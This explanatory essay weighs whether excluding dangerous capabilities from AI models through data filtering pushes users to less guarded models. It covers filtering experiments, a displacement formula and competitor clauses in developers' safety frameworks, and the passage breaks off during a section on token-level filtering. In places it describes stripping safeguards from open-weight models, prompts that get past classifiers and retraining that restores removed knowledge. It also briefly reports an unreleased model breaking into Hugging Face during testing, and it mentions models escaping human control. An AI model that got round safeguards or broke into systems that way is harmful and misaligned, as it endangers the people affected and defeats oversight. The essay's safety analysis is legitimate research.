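# Does excluding capabilities from AI models push users to less restricted ones?

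## Excluding a capability, and the objection that users will go elsewhere

Capability exclusion means training an AI model so that it lacks a chosen ability or body of knowledge, such as skill at breaking into computers or a detailed understanding of pathogens. With most other safety measures, the model keeps the ability, and the developer either trains it to decline certain requests or screens what users ask. Exclusion is mainly a defence against misuse, on the reasoning that nobody can trick a model into revealing what it never learned. A common objection is that exclusion leaves the total risk unchanged, because it makes the model less useful and people who need the missing part will switch to another model, perhaps one with no safeguards at all.

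### How developers leave a capability out

A language model gains its abilities in two main stages. During pretraining, the developer trains it on billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialised chips or more, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Fine-tuning comes next and needs much less computing. The developer shows the model examples of good answers, or rewards the answers that human raters prefer, until it behaves like a usable assistant. Most of a model's core knowledge comes from pretraining and is hard to remove later, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026).

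Data filtering removes text on a chosen subject from the training data so that the model does not learn it. Typically, a classifier (a program that scores each document for the unwanted subject) scans the whole collection, and the developer drops whatever it flags. Researchers at Anthropic, writing on the company's Alignment Science Blog, wanted to remove material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their best classifier scored 0.96 on a scale where 1 means that it catches every harmful document and flags no harmless one, but running it over everything took too much computation. They used a much smaller one that scored 0.94, then pretrained pairs of models to measure the effects of the filtering.

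In the best-known public experiment, *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a team from the University of Oxford, the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data without the text most relevant to biological weapons. Casper and colleagues note that the filter used less than 1% of the computing used to train the model, though it also removed many harmless documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filters individual tokens, the words and fragments of words that a model reads, so a document can lose a dangerous passage and keep the rest.

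It is hard to know how much of this commercial developers do. OpenAI wrote in the documentation for an open-weight model that it had filtered out hazardous biosecurity material, but Stella Biderman of EleutherAI told Fortune (2025) that the large companies are "incredibly secretive" about pretraining. Filtering also doesn't always work. Casper and colleagues cite a test on OpenAI's gpt-oss in which one version of filtering was ineffective, and they interpret the research so far as showing that filtering works better on whole scientific domains than on niche topics or habits such as rudeness.

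A developer can also try to remove knowledge after training with "unlearning" methods, which fine-tune a finished model until it no longer shows the chosen ability. This costs far less than retraining from scratch, and Bengio and colleagues think it can make models substantially safer, but the suppressed ability has tended to come back. When the *Deep Ignorance* team began their work, safeguards added after pretraining had rarely lasted more than a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning. An excluded capability's recovery cost is the data, computing and skill needed to restore it, and an exclusion is shallow if that cost is low.

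### Having a capability and withholding it

Access restriction leaves the capability in the model but blocks or reroutes requests for it, or vets the people who ask. Developers often combine several methods. Refusal training teaches the model to decline dangerous requests, while separate classifiers block dangerous questions before they reach the model or dangerous answers before they reach the user. CNA, the Singapore news service, reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passed cybersecurity questions to an older model and that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had protections to block such work, while OpenAI also ran a "trusted access" programme for approved defenders.

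In a post on dual-use knowledge, Anthropic concedes that these layers guard against dangerous outputs but leave the underlying knowledge in the model, so a determined attacker may find a prompt that gets past them. Excluding the knowledge removes that weakness, but it affects every user. A vetting programme can give access to a vaccine laboratory and refuse a stranger, whereas a model that never learned virology can't help either of them with it. A developer can also lift a restriction for one customer by changing the account's settings, but to restore an excluded capability it has to train another version of the model.

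Users also experience refusals and excluded capabilities differently. A user who is refused knows it immediately and may be angry, especially if the request was innocent and only resembled a bad one. A user who asks about something the model doesn't know gets a vague or wrong answer and may think they asked the question badly. Most evidence about users leaving comes from refusals and restricted access, so it probably doesn't apply to exclusion without adjustment.

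The choice between excluding a capability and relying on other safeguards is different for open-weight models. Anyone can download, run and modify these models' parameters, the numbers that determine how a model turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy can switch off an external filter. Refusal training is not much harder to remove, and Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open-weight text models in circulation have been fine-tuned to disable their safeguards. The developer cannot monitor how people use the copies or recall them, so exclusion is nearly the only safeguard that remains after an open-weight release. The developer of a closed model, which users reach only through the company's own servers, has both options, and the objection is stronger there. If a good classifier stops most misuse without affecting legitimate customers, it is unclear why the developer should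 give up the capability at all.

The question is hard to answer because much dangerous knowledge is dual-use, meaning that it serves both legitimate and harmful purposes. In biology, training a model on virology papers can help someone who studies how a virus spreads in order to design a vaccine, but it can also help someone who wants to spread the virus. In computer security, a researcher looking for a flaw to repair goes through much the same steps as an intruder looking for one to exploit. Casper and colleagues list offensive hacking and defensive security as a pair so closely intertwined that nobody yet knows whether filtering can limit one without limiting the other.

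### The objection in four claims

The objection runs together several claims that need separate evidence:

1. Exclusion makes the model less useful.
2. Users therefore leave.
3. They go to models with weaker safeguards.
4. The harm done there equals the harm that exclusion prevented.

Each of these can be true while the next is false.

Usefulness loss is the drop in a model's value to legitimate users, inside or outside the excluded field, and it can happen without any of them switching to another model. Suppose a model has become worse at virology. A firm that uses it to draft contracts has no reason to notice. A hospital that asks it one virology question a month may notice but stay, because rebuilding its software around another supplier costs more than the gap does.

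Displacement, where users move some or all of their work to another model because of an exclusion or a restriction, is a matter of degree. The displacement rate can measure the share of affected users who move or the share of their affected tasks that move, and the two may differ widely. Companies already split their work between models for other reasons. The delivery company DoorDash plans to keep its most sensitive tasks with an American provider and off-load routine ones, a pattern that Fortune (2026) attributes to cheap foreign models and the perceived safety of domestic ones. A biotechnology firm could move only its pathogen questions to another model, and it would count as a displaced user even though nearly all of its work stayed where it was.

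People who leave may also choose a safe alternative, such as another closed model whose developer vets its customers, a specialised scientific tool, or a colleague. The objection holds only if they choose a less restricted alternative, meaning a model that offers the excluded capability with weaker safeguards or none. Open-weight models are the obvious candidates, but a model with weak safeguards may also lack the capability. Whether open-weight models have it depends on the capability lag, the time by which they trail the best closed models on that kind of task.

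Even if displaced users find a capable model with no safeguards, total harm may not stay the same, because it depends on who switches. If a thousand vaccine researchers switch and the one would-be poisoner gives up, harm falls even though nearly everyone has left. Harm can also increase. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that severely restricting access without offering a supervised alternative pushes activity from settings that someone can at least partly audit into settings with minimal oversight. The paper is about restrictions on open-weight models rather than excluding capabilities, but the same mechanism would apply to users who move all their work to another model.

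The claim of equal harm rests on the idea of marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds compared with a stated baseline, such as the models already available. If everyone can get a capability elsewhere, one more model that has it adds little risk. This reasoning is sound for a single release, but Bengio and colleagues point out that small additions from successive releases can build up into a large total even when each looks acceptable by itself. When a developer keeps a capability because its rivals already offer it, its model becomes part of the baseline that the next developer cites.

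### Where the argument comes from

The worry that safety makes a product less competitive is older than any of these techniques. AI safety researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the extra developer time, extra computing or lost performance involved in making sure that a system is aligned (roughly, that it pursues what people intend), compared with building one without that assurance. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* describes two extremes, one in which there is no tax and so no reason to deploy the unaligned system, and one in which the tax is so high that the aligned system is useless. The EA Forum's *Alignment tax* cites, among other works, a 2017 piece by Eliezer Yudkowsky on added development time, a 2020 talk by Paul Christiano and a 2021 paper by Amanda Askell and colleagues. Christiano distinguished between finding the will to accept the tax and doing research to lower it. A more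 precise data filter is an attempt to lower it. However, the original idea concerns a developer deciding what to build and deploy, while the displacement objection concerns customers, who can avoid the tax by switching products.

Holden Karnofsky had suggested that advanced AI could stay safe as a "tool" which, like Google Maps, works out the options and leaves a person to act. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), Gwern Branwen replied that users would prefer agents, systems that act by themselves, because they would be faster and more intelligent. If human oversight takes up half the time in a trading program's decisions, no improvement to the program can make the whole process more than twice as fast. A system that can choose which data to learn from and how long to compute will also learn and reason better. Branwen adds a short proof that the best agent can always do at least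 as well as the best tool, since an agent that takes no action except to communicate is a tool.

The proof applies to exclusion almost unchanged. A model that has a capability can in principle decline to use it, so it can match a model that lacks the capability and beat it whenever a legitimate user needs that capability. I think the market argument applies less well. Acting autonomously helps with nearly every task, while knowing how to enhance a pathogen helps with very few, so most users should have much less reason to switch. The danger also differs, because Branwen was discussing systems that might do harm of their own accord, where every user who switches adds to the risk. With misuse, the risk depends heavily on which users switch.

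### Who presses it now, and who resists

Since the summer of 2026, the objection's most vocal supporters have come from open-source AI and from people concerned with American competitiveness. The model-hosting company Hugging Face turned to a Chinese open-weight model during a cyberattack that July, after an American model's guardrails got in the way. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, says that defenders need the same capabilities as attackers. ECNS's *U.S.' restriction on Chinese open-source models access could risk falling behind rivals* (2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, concludes from the same episode that limiting American models on tasks Chinese ones handle freely only makes the country "less competitive". US Senator Kirsten Gillibrand has warned that customers who cannot count on access to American models will hedge with foreign ones.

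In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) makes a more careful version of the argument. Withholding a model delays only people who can't get a comparable capability elsewhere, so it can delay poorly funded defenders longer than the well-funded attackers it was meant to delay. Commey does not conclude that release is better, because easy access also brings in opportunists who would not have looked for a substitute. All of these arguments are about restricting access to a model or whether to release it, not about training a model to lack the capability.

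Replies to this objection differ over which safeguards to keep. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Robert W. Baird, agreed in comments to CNA that guardrails on American models were creating an opening for competitors, but he wanted developers to allocate capabilities to suitable users instead of removing the guardrails. Stephen Casper of the UK AI Security Institute, a co-author of *Deep Ignorance*, defends exclusion. In the University of Oxford's announcement (2025), he calls filtering a way to balance safety and innovation in open-source AI, because a model that never had the knowledge gives later training nothing to build on. Just Security, a law and policy journal, supports safety testing for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, which could leave fewer unguarded models for displaced users to move to.

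## When displacement cancels the safety gain

The objection's last claim is that the harm done on other models equals the harm that exclusion prevented, so exclusion does no good. Simple algebra shows how many people would have to switch to those models, and how dangerous the models would have to be, for this to be true.

### The break-even rate

Consider only the people who would misuse the model if they could. Let *a* be the expected harm per would-be misuser before the exclusion, averaged over the few who succeed and the many who fail or never try. The developer then trains a version without the capability. Would-be misusers who stay with that version do expected harm *b*, and those who move to a less restricted alternative do expected harm *c*. The displacement rate *d* is the share who move, so the average harm after the exclusion is:

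(1 − d)b + dc

Exclusion lowers total harm if this is less than *a*. Subtracting *b* from both sides turns the condition into d(c − b) < a − b. If misusers do more harm on the alternative than with the weakened model, *c* is larger than *b*, and dividing by the difference gives the break-even rate:

d = (a − b) / (c − b)

The top of the fraction is the harm prevented for each person who stays. The bottom is the extra harm when someone moves instead of staying. Exclusion reduces total harm when displacement is below the break-even rate and increases it when displacement is above that rate.

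In a hypothetical case where *a* is 10, *b* is 1 and *c* is 15, the break-even rate is 9/14, or 64%. Nearly two-thirds of would-be misusers could leave before the exclusion increased average harm, even though each one who leaves does 50% more harm than before the exclusion. If 30% leave, average harm falls from 10 to 5.2. If 80% leave, it rises to 12.2, which is worse than if the developer had changed nothing.

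The usual form of the objection, that risk stays the same, is a special case. Suppose the alternative is exactly as dangerous as the original model was, so that *c* is also 10. The break-even rate is then 100%, so harm returns to its old level only if every would-be misuser moves. If one in ten stays behind, harm falls by 9%. Harm could also stay the same if *c* were higher and the displacement rate happened to equal the break-even rate, but nobody has reason to expect that. Someone who thinks the alternatives are worse than the original is making a stronger claim, that exclusion can increase harm.

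The break-even rate depends heavily on the other numbers, which are again invented here:

| Situation | a | b | c | Break-even rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example | 10 | 1 | 15 | 64% |
| The alternative is much less capable | 10 | 1 | 5 | None: harm falls even if everyone moves |
| The alternative is as dangerous as the original | 10 | 1 | 10 | 100% |
| The alternative is far more dangerous | 10 | 1 | 30 | 31% |
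| The exclusion is shallow and misusers partly undo it | 10 | 7 | 15 | 38% |
| The original was already well guarded | 2 | 1 | 15 | 7% |

The last row is the difficult case for developers of closed models. If refusals and classifiers already stop most misuse, exclusion prevents little more, and a small amount of displacement cancels the benefit. But people who had already switched to another model because of refusals don't count toward that displacement, since they left before the exclusion.

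For an open-weight developer, *a* is already high because misusers can strip the safeguards from its model. The obvious alternatives are other open-weight models whose safeguards are just as easy to remove. An equally capable alternative is therefore about as dangerous as the original, so the break-even rate is close to 100%. Excluding a capability from an open-weight model may achieve little if everyone moves to an alternative, but it can hardly backfire unless that alternative is more capable. For any developer, *c* tends to rise as open-weight models catch up with the best closed ones, so an exclusion that is worthwhile this year may not be later.

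The formula's *d* is the share of would-be misusers who move, which is easy to get wrong. A company that counts its departing customers is mostly counting legitimate ones. The would-be misusers who move are also not a random sample. If one of ten would-be misusers is skilled and does 91 units of harm while the other nine do 1 each, the average is again 10. If only the skilled one moves and does the same harm as before, the displacement rate is just 10%, but at least 91% of the harm remains. The formula still holds, because *c* is now 91, but one can't conclude from a low displacement rate that little harm remains without knowing who moved.

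### Accidents, defence and partial moves

Models can also harm people by accident, for example by giving bad health advice or feeding a user's delusions. These accident risks are likely to grow with the number of people exposed to a poorly guarded model, as Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) argue in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London non-profit. The formula therefore leaves out the accident risk added when ordinary users switch to a less careful provider to get an excluded capability.

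This harm could be large because ordinary users greatly outnumber misusers. In the first example, 30% displacement reduced harm by 4.8 for each would-be misuser. Suppose there are a thousand ordinary users who want the same capability for every would-be misuser, and 300 of them move to a new model where each faces an extra expected harm of 0.01. Accidents then add 3, which cancels more than half of the gain. At 0.016 each, they cancel all of it. Whether such numbers are realistic depends on the capability. If exclusion prevents a chance of mass death from an engineered pathogen, slightly worse chatbot advice for some virologists matters very little by comparison. The balance is much closer for a capability whose misuse hurts one person at a time.

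The formula also counts only the harm that people do, but some users prevent harm. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company complied by switching both off for every customer. A group of security leaders organised by Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, asked the government to reverse the order. According to *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos* (Hendrix, 2026), they argued that models of this class were good but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting software flaws. Here a government restricted access to whole models, but the same reasoning would apply to excluding a capability, because removing it mostly hurts defenders if attackers have substitutes.

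That argument is weaker than it seems, because if attackers can find a nearly equivalent model, defenders usually can too, and then defenders have lost little. The loss is serious when something such as a procurement rule or a duty of confidentiality stops defenders, but not attackers, from using the substitute. It is also serious if the restricted model was clearly better than the substitute, and Stamos told Hendrix that Mythos was probably the best model for finding bugs.

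Finally, in the formula users move either all of their work or none of it, but many would move a single task. For an ordinary customer, moving one task does less harm than leaving, because the rest of the work stays on a model with good safeguards. If a firm leaves altogether, all of its employees use the product with weaker safeguards for everything, and the original provider loses the revenue and any chance of noticing suspicious activity.

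A misuser may be more dangerous when they split the work between models. They could take the excluded step to an open-weight model and keep using a stronger closed model for planning and programming. Williams and colleagues cite 2024 research on this kind of combination, in which two models with slightly different strengths enable more harm together than either does alone. The value of *c* should then be the harm a person can do with both models, which may be higher than tests of the alternative alone would suggest.

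Exclusion could also bring in some customers. Williams and colleagues mention, but don't measure, a possible "trust premium" for companies known for safety, which may find it easier to attract customers, partners and staff.

### Competitor clauses in company policy

AI companies use much the same reasoning when they decide how strongly to guard a capability they have kept. By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks, which set out which capabilities they consider dangerous and what safeguards they will apply when a model reaches them. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. The six were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

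All of these comparisons concern marginal risk, and the GovAI brief accepts that measuring it is generally sensible. The dispute is about which baseline to use. A company can compare its new model with what people can do without AI, with models from an earlier year, with its own previous model, or with its rivals' current models. Only the comparison with rivals lets a company cite another's weak safeguards as a reason to weaken its own.

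The six companies differ in how much weight they give to what other models already offer. Amazon asks whether a model gives material help beyond "other publicly available research or existing tools", which might or might not include rival models. Microsoft counts open-weight models among the tools already available. Meta built its whole approach on this comparison, because a model reaches its critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without it. Read literally, that standard means neither of two equally dangerous models would reach the threshold, because the scenario could occur with either one alone.

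OpenAI's version is the most explicit. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) distinguishes High capabilities, which significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, from Critical ones, which open routes without precedent. Severe harm here means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires of itself. In the accompanying announcement, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company sets four conditions:

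1. It must rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has changed.
2. It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
3. It must judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
4. It must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. The company had previously said that it would release nothing above medium risk. The clause is stricter than that summary suggests, since OpenAI must still keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, but outsiders can't easily check this without a clear measure of protection. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about the 2025 text, describes the standard for High-level safeguards as "super vague" and says that nobody can tell what level of assurance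 would be enough.

OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using the clause. Its internal Safety Advisory Group considers the baseline risk from other companies' deployments, among other factors, when it decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI does not have to acknowledge this publicly.

Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies that give reasons. In its 2025 policy, quoted by Williams and colleagues, Anthropic reasons that the increase in risk attributable to it is "small" once another developer has passed the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI reasons that such a release limits how much its own safeguards can achieve. In terms of the formula, both companies are describing a case in which nearly every would-be misuser can move and will do at least as much harm after moving. Strict safeguards would then cost money and prevent almost no harm.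 Williams and colleagues find this intuitively reasonable. They also suspect a commercial motive that none of the frameworks mention, because safeguards are expensive and slow to build, and a company can avoid some of the cost by matching its rivals' standards.

These clauses govern safeguards around a capability, not the exclusion of one. Under the frameworks, the required safeguards depend on which capability thresholds a model reaches. A model that successfully excluded a capability would not reach that threshold or need the safeguards, so its developer would have no reason to compare itself with others. OpenAI evidently doesn't expect to exclude capabilities often, since it wrote in the change log of its 2025 framework that "reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability".

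### How the texts changed in 2026

OpenAI has said it will revise its Preparedness Framework but has not yet replaced the competitor clause. In August 2026 it promised to "evolve" the framework (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026) after one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face during testing and early evidence suggested that another, Astra, might have Critical hacking ability. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) describes this as a rewrite of a document that no longer fits the systems OpenAI is building. In late September OpenAI was still "working on a framework" for its new practices (*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*). When it described its safety process again in November (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026), it announced no replacement. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance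 Framework* covers the company's duties under Californian and European law and contains no competitor clause, but OpenAI wrote there that the Preparedness Framework remains in use alongside it.

OpenAI did the opposite of what the clause permits during this period. It strengthened its protections against harmful hacking before releasing GPT-6 Astra, its first model at the Critical level (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). It also paused some training for two weeks and introduced monitoring that uses roughly 20% as much computing as the activity it watches. Much of this was a response to the company's own accident, so it reveals little about what OpenAI would do if a rival released an equally capable model with weak safeguards. It does give some idea of how much time and computing a company might save by matching a competitor's lower standard.

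Comparison with competitors used to be an exception in Anthropic's safety policy and is now central to it. The first version, from 2023, allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with governments. Anthropic added a broader clause in October 2024. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened with a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company had also promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time.

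Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. In the July revision, it separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it declines to commit to the second list unilaterally. It cites a collective action problem, arguing that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen.

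The new policy puts some procedure around the comparison. If Anthropic judges that AI systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry, and justifies going ahead partly on the grounds of marginal risk, it must publish four things:

- how its models and safeguards compare with those of relevant competitors;
- how that comparison affected its risk assessment;
- what benefits it expects from continuing;
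- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

If the argument plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the risk report. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, sums up the excuse the company would be disclosing as "you should see the other guy".

Comparison with rivals can also make Anthropic's obligations stricter. If it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it commits to delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, it commits to match or exceed their protection, and to delay until it does. Some safeguards are supposed to stay whatever anyone else does, including the classifiers and access controls against help with known kinds of chemical and biological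 weapons. The rewrite therefore doesn't permit Anthropic to copy the least careful company, but it drops the promise to keep Anthropic's own risk at an acceptable level whatever its rivals do.

Google DeepMind makes the comparison part of its ordinary decision about whether a risk is acceptable. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company considers what other public models can do and how well they are protected. If they are similarly capable and have few safeguards, the framework treats the marginal risk of releasing another as probably low. The company may also accept weaker protection against theft than it recommends, for example if that protection matches what other developers apply to similar models. Unlike OpenAI's policy, that part of the framework does not require the company to announce an adjustment or keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. However, the same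 version raised Google DeepMind's security standard for misuse risks and started to track some risks earlier, as Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* notes.

### Why the comparison can go wrong

To use a competitor clause honestly, a company has to know what the rival's model can do and how well it is protected. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can find this out. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections in 2025 while still unsure whether the model had crossed the threshold requiring them, and judging someone else's model is harder. Rivals keep some safeguards confidential, and others don't show up in a model's behaviour. A company's judgment is also likely to be biased, since commercial pressure gives it reasons to overrate its own safeguards and underrate a competitor's. People who argue that exclusion is pointless have the same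 difficulty, because they rely on a value for *c* that nobody has measured well.

Even a correct assessment of the rival model would not show whether displacement cancels the safety gain. For misuse, the brief lists conditions that must hold for total risk to stay the same, and they fit the formula closely. Bad actors must know that the riskier model exists and be able to switch to it easily. Williams and colleagues consider both conditions questionable. A would-be poisoner may use the most famous chatbot, and running an open-weight model can take hardware and technical skill. Each obstacle keeps the displacement rate below 100%. The third condition is that two risky models are no more useful together than one, which Williams and colleagues consider unlikely.

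The argument is weaker still for harms that don't depend on a determined person looking for the most helpful model. If a second company drops the protections that keep its model from encouraging suicide, its users are newly exposed, whatever the first company did. The brief makes a similar point about models that escape human control. If one risky model carries a 1% chance of such an event, a second could double it. Nobody is displaced in these cases, and the second model's risk adds to the first's.

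Williams and colleagues also describe two ways in which standards could fall across the industry even if every assessment were accurate. In a "race to the bottom", one company abandons a safeguard and the rest quickly follow to avoid a disadvantage. In the "boiling frog" dynamic, small reductions in safeguards add up and nobody keeps track of the total. Bengio and colleagues give a similar warning about successive releases. For illustration, ten successive decisions that each raised overall risk by 5% would together raise it by 63%. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer would slow such a decline but not stop it, because a company can stay slightly more protective than a rival whose standards are falling and still end up with much weaker safeguards than it started with.

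The 2026 texts don't show a steady decline. Google DeepMind raised one of its standards, and OpenAI added safeguards at considerable cost. Anthropic's rewrite is better evidence for the worry, since the company gave up an absolute commitment and cited other developers' behaviour as the reason. But the rewrite also added new disclosure rules, and a change in written policy doesn't measure how safe the models are.

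Other industries rarely accept this kind of excuse. Williams and colleagues write that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor had killed more people. European transport regulation does compare new systems with existing ones, but it requires the new system to be at least as safe as the state of the art, which keeps standards from falling. Their legal example is a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two is enough to cause the fatal disease. Each mine's owner can truthfully argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, yet some courts would hold all of them liable. An AI company that weakened a safeguard because the harm was available elsewhere might have to rely on the same defense as the mine owners.

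The formula treats rivals' behaviour as fixed, but much depends on how they respond when one company is more careful. Anthropic expects less careful companies to take over if careful ones stop. *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, a UChicago News article, describes a mathematical model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn of companies racing to build AI with human-level abilities across most tasks. In the model, companies spend less on safety when they have more competitors, as Anthropic would predict. However, if one company can convincingly commit to going slower and investing more in safety, its rivals slow down too, because a catastrophe would hurt them whoever caused it.

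The model describes a race to a single prize, and competition for customers may work differently. If commitments influence rivals, exclusion has an advantage over a filter because it is harder to reverse. For the same reason, a company that has excluded a capability can't respond quickly when its customers start to leave.

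## How much general ability a model loses

Most people who use a general-purpose model never ask it about pathogens or weapons, so excluding those subjects gives them a reason to switch only if it also makes the model worse at other tasks. If it doesn't, mainly specialists in those subjects have a reason to switch.

Researchers can measure the loss of ability by training two models from scratch, one on the full data and the other on the same data without the unwanted subject. They then give both models the same tests inside and outside that subject. Small models have too little knowledge of real weapons for a comparison to show much, so the experiments usually exclude a stand-in such as published virology or all of medicine.

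### Filtering out whole documents

*Deep Ignorance* trained each of its models on 550 billion tokens, the first 500 billion from English web pages and the last 50 billion from a mixture with more science and more material resembling questions and answers. To find the risky documents, it had a language model go through 15,231 papers on weapons-related biology and pick out 6,178 technical terms that rarely appear in ordinary text. A small classifier then judged the text of any document containing two or more of these terms.

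The team's strong filter skipped the second stage and dropped every document that the keyword list caught. It removed 8.42% of the web documents and 9.36% of the later mixture. The weak filter handled the web documents the same way, but in the later mixture it kept flagged documents that the classifier judged harmless, so it removed only 4.96% there. In the team's tests, the keyword list caught 98% of risky documents, but only 44% to 58% of the documents it flagged were risky.

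The team trained the filtered models on as many tokens as the unfiltered one, so any drop in a filtered model's performance was not due to seeing less text. With the weak filter, the team also replaced the documents removed from the later mixture with others that contained the listed terms but that the classifier had approved, so the model still saw plenty of science.

To measure what the models knew about risky biology, the team used WMDP-Bio, a public test of knowledge that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Each question offers four answers, and always choosing the longest one scores 46%, so a model can do well without knowing any biology. The team therefore discarded the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. It also made a second test of 1,076 questions that never shows the model the options together. Instead, the team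 compares the probability the model gives to each option. Guessing scores about 25% on both tests.

| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Risky biology, options scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 76.4% | 75.7% | 76.9% |
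| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 47.1% | 47.3% | 54.1% |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 55.8% | 55.9% | 55.8% |
| Average of the four general tests | 56.0% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

When the team scored the options separately, both filters reduced the model's score to roughly chance. On the multiple-choice test, the filtered models kept half or slightly more of the unfiltered model's margin over chance.

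The general scores hardly changed, and the team reports no observed degradation of unrelated abilities. The clearest decline is on MMLU, where the strong filter lowered the score by 1.7 points and the weak filter by only 0.1. Guessing would score 25% there, so the strong filter removed nearly 9% of the model's margin over guessing. Part of that loss may come from MMLU's few biology and medical subjects.

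A drop of this size is also hard to distinguish from chance differences between training runs, because there is only one finished model for each filter. The LAMBADA score rose by seven points under the weak filter, probably not because knowing less virology helps a model finish a passage. If the mix of replacement documents or chance can move a score by seven points, it can also move one by two. The experiment makes a large general loss very unlikely but can't rule out a small one.

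Anthropic's filter for weapons material, which targeted more than biology, gave a similar result. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) compared models trained with and without filtering, describing their size only as medium. They drew the filtered data from a larger pool so that both models in a pair saw the same number of examples. Accuracy on questions about weapons-related science fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. They found no significant drop in performance on general exam questions, ordinary chemistry and biology, mathematics, or predicting prose and computer code. The mathematics results were noisy, though, and filtering helped at some settings and hurt at others.

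The post correctly describes the fall in weapons-related accuracy as a 33% reduction, but the figure is easy to misread. The unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points better than guessing, and the filter removed 2.9 of those points. Two-thirds of the measured knowledge remained, so the experiment shows that a model loses little general ability from a partial exclusion, but not how much it would lose from a complete one. Chen and colleagues also found that adding a second classifier, which had done best in their preliminary tests, slightly increased the model's score on weapons questions. They suspect that real web documents differ too much from the artificial ones they had used to test the classifiers. A developer therefore can't judge a filter by its accuracy score alone and has to train a model on the filtered data to see the filter's effect.

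The *Deep Ignorance* team tested how easily the excluded knowledge would come back by retraining its models on the papers the filter was meant to exclude. The retraining ran for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, far more than earlier safeguards had withstood, and took 17 hours on two high-end chips. The filtered models improved, but according to Kyle O'Brien, the paper's joint first author, they stayed well below the unfiltered model. The team concedes that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms, and expects that collecting good training documents would be harder for an attacker than getting the computing power.

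The filtered models could still use the missing knowledge when someone supplied it. The team had another model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. This means the filter removed facts but left the general skill of reading and applying a scientific text largely intact. A legitimate user can recover some of the lost usefulness by attaching the right paper, and a model with a search tool might find the paper itself. Would-be misusers can do the same, though they first have to find the information.

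### Filtering out single tokens

A document filter may throw out a long article about a city's finances because of one paragraph on how its hospital treats infections. It can also miss fragments of the material it is meant to remove when they appear in documents that look harmless. Researchers noticed that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, had learned some French from phrases scattered through English pages.

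In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi of Anthropic and Stanford University and the independent researcher Alec Radford tried to keep a model from learning medicine while preserving its knowledge of biology. Their classifier labels each token using the words on both sides, since "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security. They tested two ways of handling the tokens labelled as medical. In the first, the model reads the medical tokens but isn't trained to predict them. In the second, a blank marker replaces each medical token, so the model never sees it. The second method removes more knowledge but leaves gaps in the surrounding sentences.

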